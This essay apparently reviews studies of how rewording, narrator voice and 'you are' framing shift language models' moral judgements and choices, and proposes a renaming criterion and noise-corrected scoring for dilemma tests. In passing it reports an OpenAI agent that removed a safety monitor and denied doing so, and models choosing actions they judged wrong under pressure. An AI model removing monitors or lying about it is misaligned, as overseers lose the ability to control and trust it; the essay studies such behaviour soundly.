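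The researchers seem to have confused what people would do with what they should do when they checked the models against human opinion. They wanted to know whether the models predicted behaviour accurately, but they asked four annotators whether someone *should* report each of 80 cases. Close agreement with those annotators would show that the models' predictions resemble people's moral judgements, but not that the predictions are accurate.

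The third question, "Do you report it in that situation?", has a different problem. "You" could mean either the witness or the model itself, which has no parent in the story, yet the culprit may be "their parent". Two alternative templates in the appendix are worse because they do not mention a witness. In one, "somebody" commits a crime and the person responsible is "their parent", so the culprit is literally described as his own parent.

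This ambiguity affects the study's main conclusion. The models' answers about "you" were close to their answers about what is right, and yes rates averaged above 0.9 for both. The researchers infer that models follow rigid rules when deciding, even though they understand how much loyalty matters to people, and suggest that this favours some cultures' values over others. But a model that answered as an outsider had no family tie to weigh, so it could have valued loyalty highly and still answered yes. The models were less likely to report relatives than strangers even when the question was about "you", so they probably didn't always answer as outsiders, but the experiment doesn't show how often they did.

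The response rates are another hint that "you" caused difficulties. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave usable answers more than 99% of the time to the other two questions, but only 82% of the time to the question about "you". The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but it is hard to see why technical failures would cluster on one question. Perhaps the model sometimes replied that it cannot witness crimes.

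A follow-up with four versions of the open model OLMo shows that the pattern is not universal. In three versions, the yes rate for questions about "you" fell between the rates for the other two kinds of question. One version answered yes to 84% of the questions about what is right, 53% of those about "you" and 11% of those about what people do. Another version was more confident that people report crimes (75%) than that reporting them is right (58%).

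### Judging Dana's choice and making it

The models in the whistleblower study only answered questions. Reblitz-Richardson also had models choose an action, and made the model's role in the case clear by writing "You are Dana". Dana has the same job, colleagues and obligations as in the third-person version, so the right choice should be the same.

The main test used OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, which judged each case several times and acted in it 32 times. Reblitz-Richardson counted a contradiction when the model reliably judged some other option to be right but chose the forbidden one in most of its attempts. This happened in 19% of the scenarios where the model's behaviour allowed a comparison, and in 10% of copies of the same scenarios without the pressure. It happened in 58% when a system message ordered the model to break the rule, which shows that the test could detect a large gap.

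The one-in-five figure covers only 136 of 397 scenarios, so it is not a general rate of hypocrisy. Reblitz-Richardson first removed the others, in which the model either almost never broke the rule or kept changing its judgement. The 397 include the original 248 scenarios and variants of them with a different moral rule at stake. The comparison with the copies is also uncertain, because the pressure raised the rate by about 10 percentage points with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 19.

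Still, the study handles noise better than some others. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts it with a 2025 study by George Strakhov and Claude, in which 47.6% of 351 paired choices reversed when models went from judging to acting. The 2025 study took one random answer from each version and counted changes in both directions, so chance could have produced some of the reversals.

A more serious difficulty is that OLMo-3 could reason before it judged but not before it acted, so the gap might merely reflect haste. To deal with this, Reblitz-Richardson ran a version in which the model gave only a letter in both roles. The measure was the probability that the model assigned to the forbidden option. The part of the gap due to pressure is

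$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}})_{\text{pressure}} - (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}})_{\text{no pressure}}$$

When the model could reason before judging, the gap under pressure in the 136 scenarios was 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18, and *E* was 0.054. When it could not reason in either role, the gap fell to 0.084 and *E* to 0.030. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from the unequal chance to reason. The remaining gap is small, but its uncertainty interval excludes zero.

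Reblitz-Richardson also used the letter-only version to compare five models on a fuller set of 586 scenarios, which did not depend on any model's behaviour:

| Model | *E* | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |
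| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |

Only Llama and OLMo-3 show a gap, though the evidence is too weak to show whether Qwen2.5 has one on the scenarios that put it under the most pressure. Tulu 3 and Meta's own version of Llama-3.1 started from the same pretrained model, but only Meta's version has the gap, so something in the later training must make the difference.

Some scenarios set loyalty against fairness by letting the agent favour someone from her own group. Of all the scenarios, these are the most likely to involve a tie that gives the agent a reason others lack. But Dana would have that reason in both versions, so it could not justify judging one way and acting another.

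The results for loyalty depended heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. OLMo-3 contradicted itself in none of the 11 that Claude wrote and in 5 of the 13 (38%) that GPT wrote. Reblitz-Richardson read all 24 without knowing which model wrote each one and found no sign that either had mislabelled the right answer more often. The gap was smaller when measured by probability instead of by a majority of attempts, with 0.13 for Claude's scenarios and 0.22 for GPT's, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The most likely explanation is that a few scenarios fell just on either side of the halfway mark. With so few scenarios, neither 0% nor 38% is a reliable estimate of how models treat loyalty.

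Letting the model think before it acted usually brought its choice closer to its judgement. Reblitz-Richardson compared reasoning about what was at stake with an equally long restatement of the facts. The reasoning lowered the probability of the forbidden option by 0.35 for Llama and by 0.08 for OLMo-3, which mostly ran out of space before finishing. The models also improved on the copies without pressure, so the reasoning probably did not counter temptation specifically.

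Reasoning also did not always make the models kinder. In another set of scenarios, following an approval procedure would let an absent person come to harm, and the agent could prevent this by openly breaking the rule. GPT-OSS-20B chose to protect the person in 140 of 258 cases when it answered immediately, but in only 65 after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have made it more likely to follow the stated rule, whether or not the rule protected anyone.

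### Comparing the four kinds of change

The studies report results as flip rates, points on a scale, yes rates and probabilities. A rough way to compare them is to calculate the smallest share of answers that must have changed. If a study gives only averages, the true share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

| Change | Versions compared | Share of answers that changed |
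|---|---|---|
| Voice, mixed with wording and labels | Original quarrel and point-of-view rewrite | 24.3% |
| Party | Narrator and opponent | At least 37% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Question | "Is it right?" and "Do people?" | At least about 40% |
| Question | "Is it right?" and "Do you?" | Between 0% and about 20% |
| Role | Judging and acting under pressure, letter only | At least about 6% for OLMo-3 |

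The largest changes occurred when the models' task changed from judging to either predicting or speaking for one side of a quarrel. The models and items differ from row to row, so the order of the smaller effects means little.

None of the five studies measured the effect of changing only the voice. The closest is probably the letter-only test of OLMo-3 without any pressure, where the main differences were the pronoun and the role. Moving from "Dana" to "You are Dana" raised the average probability of the forbidden option by about 4 percentage points. This is much smaller than 24%, but it is only a net change in one small model, and choosing an action is a different task from judging one.

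It is unclear how far these results apply to current models, which are much more capable and usually reason before they answer. Some evidence suggests that reasoning would help. It narrowed the gap between judgement and action, and in *CLASH* the models that reasoned at length were generally better at working out what a character would think. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same instructions in three different arrangements, extended reasoning hardly made its verdicts more consistent. All three arrangements produced the same verdict in 69% of cases with reasoning and 68% without it.

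Greater capability may not be enough either. Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama started from the same base model, but only one of them acted against its own judgement under pressure. Developers change their training methods with nearly every release, so each new model needs its own test.

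## What changes when "you" refers to the AI itself?

"You are Dana" specifies whose place a model should take, but many test items are less clear. Suppose one reads: "Your sister is in the first boat and two strangers are in the second. You can reach only one boat. What should you do?" People without a sister will imagine having one. A language model has no sister either, and it can interpret the question in at least three ways.

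| What the model does | Who the agent is | What becomes of the tie | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines a human agent | A person with a sister | It stays, and may give that person an agent-relative reason | What such a person should do |
| Plays a character | The character | It stays, but the character may not care about it | What the character would do |
| Answers as itself | The model | It disappears | What the model should do about three strangers |

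If the model imagines a human agent, the item is a version of Mara's case. If it plays a character, the item tests how well it plays the role. For example, a model playing a man who has never forgiven his sister might steer for the strangers without judging that he should. A model that answers as itself is in Ivo's position, so it can reasonably choose the second boat or point out that it has no sister.

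The evaluator often sees only the choice, not how the model understood the question. Let *h* be the share of runs in which the model imagines a human agent, and suppose that it answers as itself in the rest. If it saves the sister in a share *a* of the runs where it imagines a human and a share *b* of the others, the overall share is

$$S = h\,a + (1-h)\,b$$

With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5, *S* is 0.5. This model answers consistently under each reading, but its results look the same as those of a model that answers at random.

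According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's researchers work on an "ideal persona" for Claude, so a chatbot that answers "as itself" is partly speaking as a character its developer designed. That character has no sister, so the family tie still disappears. But *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, says the company expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default" because of the human text in its training. A model might therefore imagine a human agent even when the evaluator wanted its own answer.

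### An android with a gun

In ABHBench, Li and colleagues had models answer as a fictional machine rather than as themselves. The dilemmas come from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids. In a text-only version of one scene, the prompt begins "You are an android, making decisions in a real situation." The android is helping the police stop other androids that threaten human lives. A robotics pioneer has information that could prevent further harm, but will share it only if the android shoots his household android.

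To test the effect of perspective, the researchers rewrote the prompt to begin "An android is in a real situation" and to ask "which of the valid choices do you prefer?" They gave both versions to seven models in five conditions: as bare text, with the game's dialogue, with its images, with both, and in the full game scene. Three of the models chose to shoot at these rates:

| Model | Text only, "you are an android" | Text only, observer | With dialogue, "you are an android" | With dialogue, observer |
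|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1% | 91.5% | 6.8% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 87.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 22.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% | 24.6% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Of the 35 comparisons, 18 were significant at the 5% level. If the rewrite had no effect, we would expect about 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 such results by chance. Li and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. The smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/35, or about 0.0014, the next smallest below 0.05/34, and so on. Thirteen comparisons remained significant. The observer version made shooting more common in five of them and less common in eight.

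The rewrite clearly affected the answers, but we cannot tell which of its changes did so. It replaced "you" with "an android", so the agent in the story was still an android but no longer the model itself. The model was also asked to state a preference instead of choosing an act. Li and colleagues conclude that perspective changes models' decisions, which is right only if "perspective" covers all of these changes.

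Some of the differences could be reasonable. An onlooker can hope for an outcome that the agent should not bring about, so a model might refuse to shoot as the android but still prefer, as an observer, that the police get their information. That would fit Gemma's answers. The opposite shift could also be reasonable, because the android is on a police mission and may have a duty that an observer lacks. That would fit o3's answers. Neither explanation fits GLM-4.5V, which shifted one way on bare text and the other way when the prompt included dialogue.

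Shifts of this size also occurred when the perspective stayed the same. In the full game scene, Mistral Small 3.2 chose to shoot in 39.0% of its answers as the android and 91.5% as an observer. But when the researchers kept it in the android's place and showed it only the latest screenshot instead of a grid of sixteen, its rate rose to 93.2%. This rise is not pure noise, because one screenshot contains less information than sixteen, but it suggests that this model's choice was generally easy to change. The game scene was also not a clean test of first-person framing, because each model received notes it had written earlier in the game, and five of the seven had written theirs in the third person.

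Li and colleagues also ask whether a model will sacrifice "its own kind". In one reply, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned that "as an android myself" it had to consider whether androids have moral standing comparable to humans. But the answer does not depend on who is asking. Loyalty to other androids would be an agent-relative reason, but Claude's choices show little sign of it. In another scenario, the android could save a human worker from a trolley by pushing an android of its own make and model off a bridge, and Claude chose to do so 94.1% of the time. It shot the household android only 0.8% of the time.

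Several models showed this pattern, which the researchers call an inconsistency. That seems too harsh. Unlike a trolley, the pioneer can be reasoned with and could simply hand over the information, and Claude's reply objected to his coercion.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### What ties could an AI system have?

A prompt cannot give a model a sister, but AI systems have other relations that might matter in a similar way, most obviously with a user. In the January 2026 edition of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to help both society in general and the particular people it is working for. Suppose Mara and Pavel both want the last seat on a ferry, and each has an assistant that runs on the same model. Each assistant should try to get the seat for its own user, so the two have different agent-relative reasons even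 though they are identical software.

Users can cancel some of what an assistant owes them, as Ben can release Ann from her promise. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret that users can now override the duty to control and communicate side effects. Overriding this duty differs from Ben's release of Ann, because Ben can give up only his own lift, while side effects may harm people other than the user.

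ABHBench contains a fictional tie of this kind. Kara is a household android whose owner orders her to stay away while he threatens a child. GLM-4.5V chose to protect the child every time, but GPT-4o mini did so in 9.7% of cases. The orders came from Kara's owner, not from the model's own user, so the result is at best indirect evidence of how GPT-4o mini would treat a user's instructions.

A system might also have special reasons because of what it has done. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Any agent that noticed the missing monitor would have had a reason to report it, but only the agent that had removed it could admit to removing it. If software cannot be responsible for anything, as some people will say, the duty to put things right falls on OpenAI, which still has a duty that a rival company does not.

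Promises are a harder case. Suppose Ann's AI assistant tells Ben, "A car will be there at eight." On Hart's account, a promise gives Ben authority over the promiser's will on one matter. It is unclear whether the assistant has such a will. Ann could also switch it off before eight, and it may have no record of the conversation by then. The natural view is that Ann owes Ben the car because she let the assistant speak for her. If the assistant had offered the car without her permission, Ben might have a complaint against the company that made it.

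It is also hard to see what prerogative a model could have. Scheffler's formula multiplies the agent's loss by *M*, and if a model has nothing to lose, the result is zero however large *M* is. On one of ABHBench's scales, choices that protect the android's existence score higher. That makes sense for the android, because the story presents it as having a life to lose. An evaluator who asks a model to risk "your existence" assumes that the model has an existence that matters to it, which is disputed.

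### Do developers' rules limit conduct or set goals?

Anthropic and OpenAI also prohibit their models from doing certain things. In Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company explains that it uses "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviours "in which Claude should never engage". Suppose that helping to make a nerve agent is one of them. A limit on conduct and a goal would then look like this:

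$$\textbf{Conduct:}\quad \forall x\,\big(x \text{ must act such that } [\,x \text{ never helps to make a nerve agent}\,]\big)$$

$$\textbf{Goal:}\quad \forall x\,\big(x \text{ must ensure that } [\,\text{nobody helps to make a nerve agent}\,]\big)$$

Anthropic's wording fits the limit on conduct, because it covers what Claude does and does not tell Claude to stop other chatbots from doing the same. If Claude could prevent two other chatbots from helping to make a nerve agent by giving such help once itself, it would have to refuse, as Nora must refuse to kill Sam. Anthropic also wants Claude's ethics to function "within the boundaries of the hard constraints", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The word "boundaries" fits the same reading, since an agent respects a boundary by staying inside it rather than by getting as many others as possible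 to do so.

The reasons for these constraints differ from those philosophers usually give in Nora's case. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's central reason is its worry that it will fail to give Claude good enough values. It also thinks firm rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. These are reasons for adopting a policy, so they are closer to rule consequentialism than to the idea that people are inviolable.

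They also make the apparent irrationality of constraints less troubling. Suppose a user tells Claude that one forbidden act would prevent two others, and let *t* be the probability that this is true. Even someone who cared only about the number of forbidden acts should want Claude to comply only if

$$2t > 1$$

Nora can see the gunmen, but a chatbot often has only the user's word that they exist. Anyone can type such a story, so *t* is likely to be far below one half.

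OpenAI's prohibitions have a slightly different form. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include the wording "Our models should never be used to facilitate", followed by a list of grave harms, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left these principles unchanged. OpenAI presents them as its own commitments. For a developer *x*, the rule is roughly:

$$\forall x\,\big(x \text{ must ensure that } [\,\text{nobody uses } x\text{'s models to cause grave harm}\,]\big)$$

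This is agent-relative because it makes OpenAI responsible for its own models and not for Anthropic's. But it does not settle whether one copy of GPT should help with one attack if doing so would stop other copies from helping with two.

Other parts of OpenAI's guidance suggest that the copy should refuse. Mowshowitz describes a new note that GPT should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action, just as Nora cannot avoid her constraint by asking Carl to shoot. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

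One of the five values in the revised Spec is to minimise harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. That is narrower than an instruction to bring about the least harmful outcome by any means, because a model can meet both requirements without interfering whenever it expects someone else to cause harm.

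Because of such rules, a model could give different answers about itself and about a human being without contradiction. For example, a security engineer might be able to stop two cyberattacks only by launching a smaller one. A model might answer that she may launch it but that the model itself may not, because its developer's doubts about the model's values don't apply to her. That reason would not justify different answers about "you" and about another AI system with the same developer, rules and information.

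However, evaluators cannot infer a model's answers from its developer's guidelines alone. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec.

### What people expect of a robot

People, too, may apply different standards to human and artificial agents. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) told volunteers about a runaway train in a mine. Some read that a repairman could divert it, killing one miner to save four, and others read that a robot could. Volunteers more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed it more than the repairman if it did nothing.

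Neither agent had a tie to any of the miners, so a reason like Mara's cannot explain the difference. A constraint against killing would seem to apply to both. Perhaps people sympathise with a man who cannot bring himself to kill, but not with a machine. Or they may see the robot's choice as a policy its makers adopted in advance. The makers would then be in the position of the rescue service, which has good reason to prefer "most lives first" even if it would not blame Mara for saving her daughter.

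The experiments are old, and people who use chatbots every day might answer differently. But if the difference persists, people's judgments about a repairman are a poor standard for judging a model's answers about what it should do.

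## Which rewrites keep the meaning of a test dilemma, and how should they be scored?

If people have good reason to expect more of a robot than of a repairman, replacing the repairman with a robot changes the moral question. An evaluator who treats the two versions as paraphrases will count reasonable answers as mistakes. Evaluators therefore need to decide, before running a test, which rewrites should not change the verdict. They have to do this without an answer key and without taking sides on whether Mara may save her daughter or must save the larger number.

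### A criterion based on renaming

An item has seven parts that can affect the answer.

| Part | In Mara's case |
|---|---|
| Agent | Mara, who steers the rescue craft |
| Ties | The girl in the first boat is Mara's daughter, and the two people in the second are strangers to her |
| Facts | Mara can reach only one boat, and whoever she does not reach will drown |
| Available information | Mara knows all of this |
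| Options | Go to the first boat or to the second |
| Question | What should Mara do? |
| Answerer's role | Judge her choice |

A rewrite keeps the meaning of a dilemma if it renames people uniformly, keeps the relationships between them the same, and changes nothing else. "Uniformly" means that each person has one new name throughout and that no two people share a name. "You" and "I" count as names too, as long as the text makes clear whom they stand for.

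In symbols, let π be the renaming, and let the letters stand for the seven parts in the order of the table:

$$(a, T, F, K, O, Q, r)\;\longrightarrow\;(\pi(a), \pi(T), \pi(F), \pi(K), \pi(O), \pi(Q), r)$$

Suppose a rewrite exchanges the names Mara and Ivo throughout, so that Ivo steers, the girl is Ivo's daughter, and Mara watches from the shore. This rewrite passes because the person steering is still the girl's parent. An agent swap, in which Ivo steers but the girl is still Mara's daughter, fails because it applies π to the agent but not to the ties.

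The verdict has to change its names as well. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two kinds of consistency that developers might want from a language model:

$$\text{invariance: } f(g(x)) = f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{equivariance: } f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

Here g changes the input and g′ makes the corresponding change to the output. If g changes Mara's name to Lena, the answer "Mara should save her daughter" should become "Lena should save her daughter", which is equivariance. An evaluator who records both answers as "the first boat" can test for invariance instead, since the recorded answer should stay the same.

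A rewrite can fail this narrow criterion and still deserve the same verdict. Painting the boats green adds a fact, but nobody thinks the colour matters. Changing the weather is harmless in most quarrels between flatmates, but in a sea rescue it might affect who can reach whom. An evaluator has to judge that the new fact is morally irrelevant before including rewrites like these, whereas a uniform renaming requires no such judgement.

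### Why the criterion does not favour agent-neutral morality

The criterion follows from universality, which requires the same judgement about anyone in relevantly similar circumstances, and one further assumption:

1. A uniform renaming gives the new agent the same ties, abilities, information and options as the original agent.
2. The two agents' circumstances therefore differ only in who the agents are.
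3. Being Lena and not Mara is not, in itself, a relevant difference.
4. Therefore, if Mara should save her daughter, Lena should save hers.

Universality alone does not guarantee the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes universality from *generality*. A reason is general if the principle behind it contains no proper names or similar expressions. "Everyone has a reason to save Mara's daughter" is universal but not general, and someone who accepted it could consistently change the verdict if the girl became Lena's daughter. Hardly anybody holds such a principle about an invented girl, but many people think that God's commands give them reasons, which is the encyclopedia's example of a principle that is not general. It is therefore safest to rename only invented characters.

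None of these steps assumes that Mara's reasons are also reasons for Ivo. Two rival principles show this:

| Principle | Mara steers | Lena steers and the girl is Lena's | Ivo steers and the girl is Mara's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save your own child if you can, and otherwise save as many people as possible | Save the girl | Save the girl | Save the strangers |
| Save as many people as possible | Save the strangers | Save the strangers | Save the strangers |

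Each principle gives the same answer for Mara as for Lena, so both pass the renaming test. Only the agent-neutral principle also gives that answer for Ivo. An evaluator who demanded one answer across the whole row would therefore mark down the parental principle for its content, even though anyone can apply it consistently. The encyclopedia warns against confusing universality with agent-neutrality, and suggests that attempts to derive one from the other, such as R. M. Hare's in 1963, have encouraged the confusion.

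Particularists can accept the criterion too, because renaming adds no further feature that could cancel a reason.

### Ten rewrites of Mara's case

The original item reads: "Mara can reach only one boat. Her daughter is in the first and two strangers are in the second. What should Mara do?"

| Rewrite | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Mara ... What should you do?" | Same, if the answerer still judges the choice and does not answer as itself | "You" is another name for Mara, who still has a daughter |
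| Everyone has a new name | Same | The ties move with the names |
| Mara tells the story as "I" | Same, if the answerer can rely on her account | A claim by Mara replaces a stated fact |
| "What should Ivo, who knows what Mara knows and has no ties, advise her to do?" | Same, if "advise" means answering Mara's own question | Her ties count, and Ivo's lack of ties does not |
| "What should Ivo hope that Mara does?" | Different | Ivo can hope for an outcome that Mara has no duty to produce |
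| Ivo steers, and the girl is still Mara's daughter | Different | The agent no longer has the tie |
| Ivo steers, and his own daughter is in the first boat | Same, if he has Mara's abilities and information, and fathers and mothers have the same reasons | The tie has moved with the agent |
| "Should" becomes "may" or "would" | Different | The question is now about permission or prediction |
| An AI system steers | Different | It has no daughter, and its developer's rules may apply |
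| "What rule should all rescuers follow?" | Different | The answer depends on how a policy would work in many cases |

Strictly speaking, the request for advice fails the criterion because it changes both the question and the answerer's role. The table lists it as a conditional case because one reading of "advise" gives both questions the same answer. An evaluator can make that reading explicit by writing, "Mara asks Ivo what she ought to do. What is the correct answer to her question?" If Ivo can see a sandbank that Mara cannot, the available information has changed too, and the answers may differ.

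The two items in which Ivo steers differ only in who the girl's parent is. The agent's name, his sex and the narrator stay the same. Comparing these items is therefore a better way to measure how much weight a model gives to kinship than comparing Mara with Ivo, which could also pick up the model's opinion about mothers.

Questions with different meanings can still have logically connected answers. If Mara *should* save her daughter, then she *may*, so a model that affirms the "should" and denies the "may" has contradicted itself. An evaluator can score this as a one-way check, but there is no such check for "would" and "should" because neither implies the other.

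Li and colleagues concluded from their android experiment that third-person results "cannot stand in for first-person behavior". The AI version would be different even if the answers had matched, because a verdict about Mara is not a verdict about an AI system. An evaluator could give the system its own tie to someone in the dilemma, for instance by putting its user in the first boat, but that would be a new dilemma about what assistants owe to users.

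Even a rewrite meant to change only one word can easily change more. Reblitz-Richardson kept the facts and sentence order the same in both versions of each scenario, and the lengths within 15% of each other. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. They used a program to check that the two wordings of each instruction allowed the same answers and did not reverse the question. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark after review, partly because one instruction swapped the meanings of yes and no, which made every model look less consistent than it was. The same would happen if one version of Mara's case asked "Should Mara save her daughter?" and the other asked "Would it be wrong for Mara to save her daughter?"

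### Can the answerer believe the narrator?

The change of narrator is the hardest row to settle. Readers usually accept what a third-person narrator tells them, so they take "Mara could reach only one boat" as a fact of the case. If Mara herself says "I could reach only one boat", she may want to excuse herself, and a careful reader might conclude only that this is her account.

Suppose that one in five people in Mara's position could in fact have reached both boats, and that half of those people would later deny it. Everyone who could reach only one boat tells the truth. The probability that a narrator who claims to have had no choice really had none is then

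$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

The remaining 11% is the chance that she let people drown needlessly, so a reader could reasonably blame her a little more than if an all-knowing narrator had told her story.

Credibility matters less when someone has yet to make the choice she describes. A person who asks "Which boat should I go to?" has a strong reason to describe her situation accurately, because a false description would get her bad advice. People who ask strangers whether they were to blame for a quarrel don't have that reason. Pending decisions are therefore better for testing voice than the Reddit conflicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

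Their results suggest that models do judge a narrator's credibility. In one conflict, a man's girlfriend asks him for a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine has often given her severe anxiety, so he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. The original post ends with the man asking whether he was wrong to question her. When the rewrite replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the conflicts, telling the models that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say the models apply "credibility heuristics", treating self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

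Some of this is reasonable. Friends who heard about the quarrel may know something, so their disapproval is weak evidence against the narrator. The man's self-confidence might suggest that he was less gentle than he claims. But he asked the same question about the tea in both versions, and one defensive sentence hardly seems enough to justify moving from no blame to sole blame.

A model can also give a narrator's account too much weight. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, because a sound judgement should hold up against the user's own premises. When a verdict changes with the narrator, the cause could be this kind of flattery, reasonable caution, or both, and the flip rate does not show which.

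Three versions can separate voice from credibility:

| Version | Grammatical person | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I could reach only one boat." | First | Mara's word |
| "By Mara's account, she could reach only one boat." | Third | Mara's word |
| "Mara could reach only one boat." | Third | Fact |

The versions that rely on Mara's word differ only in voice, so their verdicts should agree. The two third-person versions differ only in whether the claim is certain, so a gap between their verdicts shows how much the answerer doubts her. The phrase "by Mara's account" could itself sound sceptical, so it would be sensible to try several phrasings.

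If the evaluator is not interested in credibility, a simpler solution is to add this sentence to every version: "Everything in this account is true, and it leaves out nothing important." The second half is needed because truthful people can still mislead by omission. The first-person and third-person versions then satisfy the criterion, and the evaluator can count a changed verdict as a flip.

### Separating flips from noise

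Evaluators have to sort the rewrites before they see the answers. Otherwise they could excuse a changed answer by deciding afterwards that the rewrite had changed the meaning. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sorts its data into "invariant", "dependent" and "agnostic" cases, and has separate scoring guides for the invariant and dependent ones. Scoring long answers this way is noisy. Three judges all gave the same score only 65.2% to 81.0% of the time, depending on the data and the guide. Most dilemmas like Mara's are a choice between two boats, and recording only that choice avoids much of this noise.

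The possible answers should include "either is permissible". Without that option, a model might name different boats on different occasions even though its answer would consistently be that Mara may go to either. Refusals and replies such as "I don't have a daughter" each need their own category. Differences in phrasing should not count as a flip, so "She should turn towards her daughter" and "the first boat" should be scored as the same verdict. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways.

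To measure the noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues put each item to a model four times, twice in each wording. They then compared how often the model agreed with itself across wordings and within the same wording. The corresponding measure for flips is

$$\text{excess flips} = \text{flip rate between versions} - \text{noise floor}$$

where the noise floor is the average for the two versions. A little algebra shows what this measures. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model sends Mara to her daughter with probability p in one version and q in the other. If its answers are independent of one another, the expected excess is

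$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

On average, the subtraction removes the randomness and leaves only the effect of the rewrite, but squaring makes moderate effects look tiny. If a rewrite moves a model's probability of giving a particular verdict from 0.5 to 0.7 on every item, the excess is only 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A model that always gives the same verdict on the same wording, but reverses it on 4% of the items when they are rewritten, has the same excess.

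A very erratic model can therefore look stable, which is why Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results for a model whose repeated answers match less than 90% of the time on a task. Recent models fall on both sides of that threshold. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when identical moral prompts were repeated days or weeks apart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, a Claude Haiku model 97.5%, and a model called Luna only 85.6%. Luna's average over a set of items hardly changed, however. For a model like this, an evaluator can ask each version of the dilemma many times, estimate p and q directly, and report the difference without squaring it.

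### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 dilemmas like Mara's and puts them to two imaginary models, Alder and Birch. All the figures below are invented.

| Comparison | Must the verdicts agree? | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identical item, asked again | Noise floor | 4% | 5% |
| "Mara" and "You are Mara" | Yes | 6% | 15% |
| Mara's case and the same case with new names | Yes | 5% | 9% |
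| Mara, and Ivo with his own daughter | Yes | 6% | 12% |
| Mara, and Ivo with Mara's daughter | No | 62% | 7% |

An evaluator who treated all four rewrites as paraphrases would average the flip rates. Alder's average would be about 20% and Birch's about 11%, so Birch would seem more consistent.

On the three comparisons where verdicts must agree, Alder's differ 5.7% of the time on average and Birch's 12%. Subtracting each model's noise floor leaves 1.7 percentage points for Alder and 7 for Birch. Birch is less consistent because its verdicts depend on a pronoun or a name more often than Alder's do. It looked better only because its verdicts rarely changed in the agent swap.

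The agent swap belongs in a separate part of the results. A useful figure is the difference that the tie makes:

$$t = P(\text{save the girl} \mid \text{Mara steers}) - P(\text{save the girl} \mid \text{Ivo steers})$$

The girl is Mara's daughter in both cases. Suppose Alder sends Mara to the girl in 70% of the dilemmas and Ivo in 10%, so t is 60 percentage points. For Birch, the shares are 12% and 9%, so t is 3 points. Alder evidently gives a parent's tie considerable weight, while Birch nearly always saves the larger number, whoever is steering. Neither figure counts for or against the model. A parent seeking advice might prefer Alder and an act consequentialist might prefer Birch, and both could find the figures useful.

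A large t is evidence of an agent-relative view but not proof. Alder might think that a mother has the best chance of saving her own child, which would be an agent-neutral reason to send Mara to the girl. The items should therefore specify that every rescuer has the same chance of success. A t near zero is also ambiguous unless the evaluator reports both shares, because a model that always saved Mara's daughter would have the same t as one that never did.

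The test also needs some pairs where the verdict obviously should change, such as one version in which only the first boat is empty and another in which only the second is. Otherwise, a model that always answered "the second boat" would get a perfect score for consistency.

With 200 dilemmas, Alder's excess amounts to about three verdicts per comparison, which could easily be chance. The evaluator should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole dilemmas, because the versions of one dilemma are not independent evidence. General claims about language models need similar care, because models from one company share much of their training. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 models by developer, two of their four main claims no longer held.

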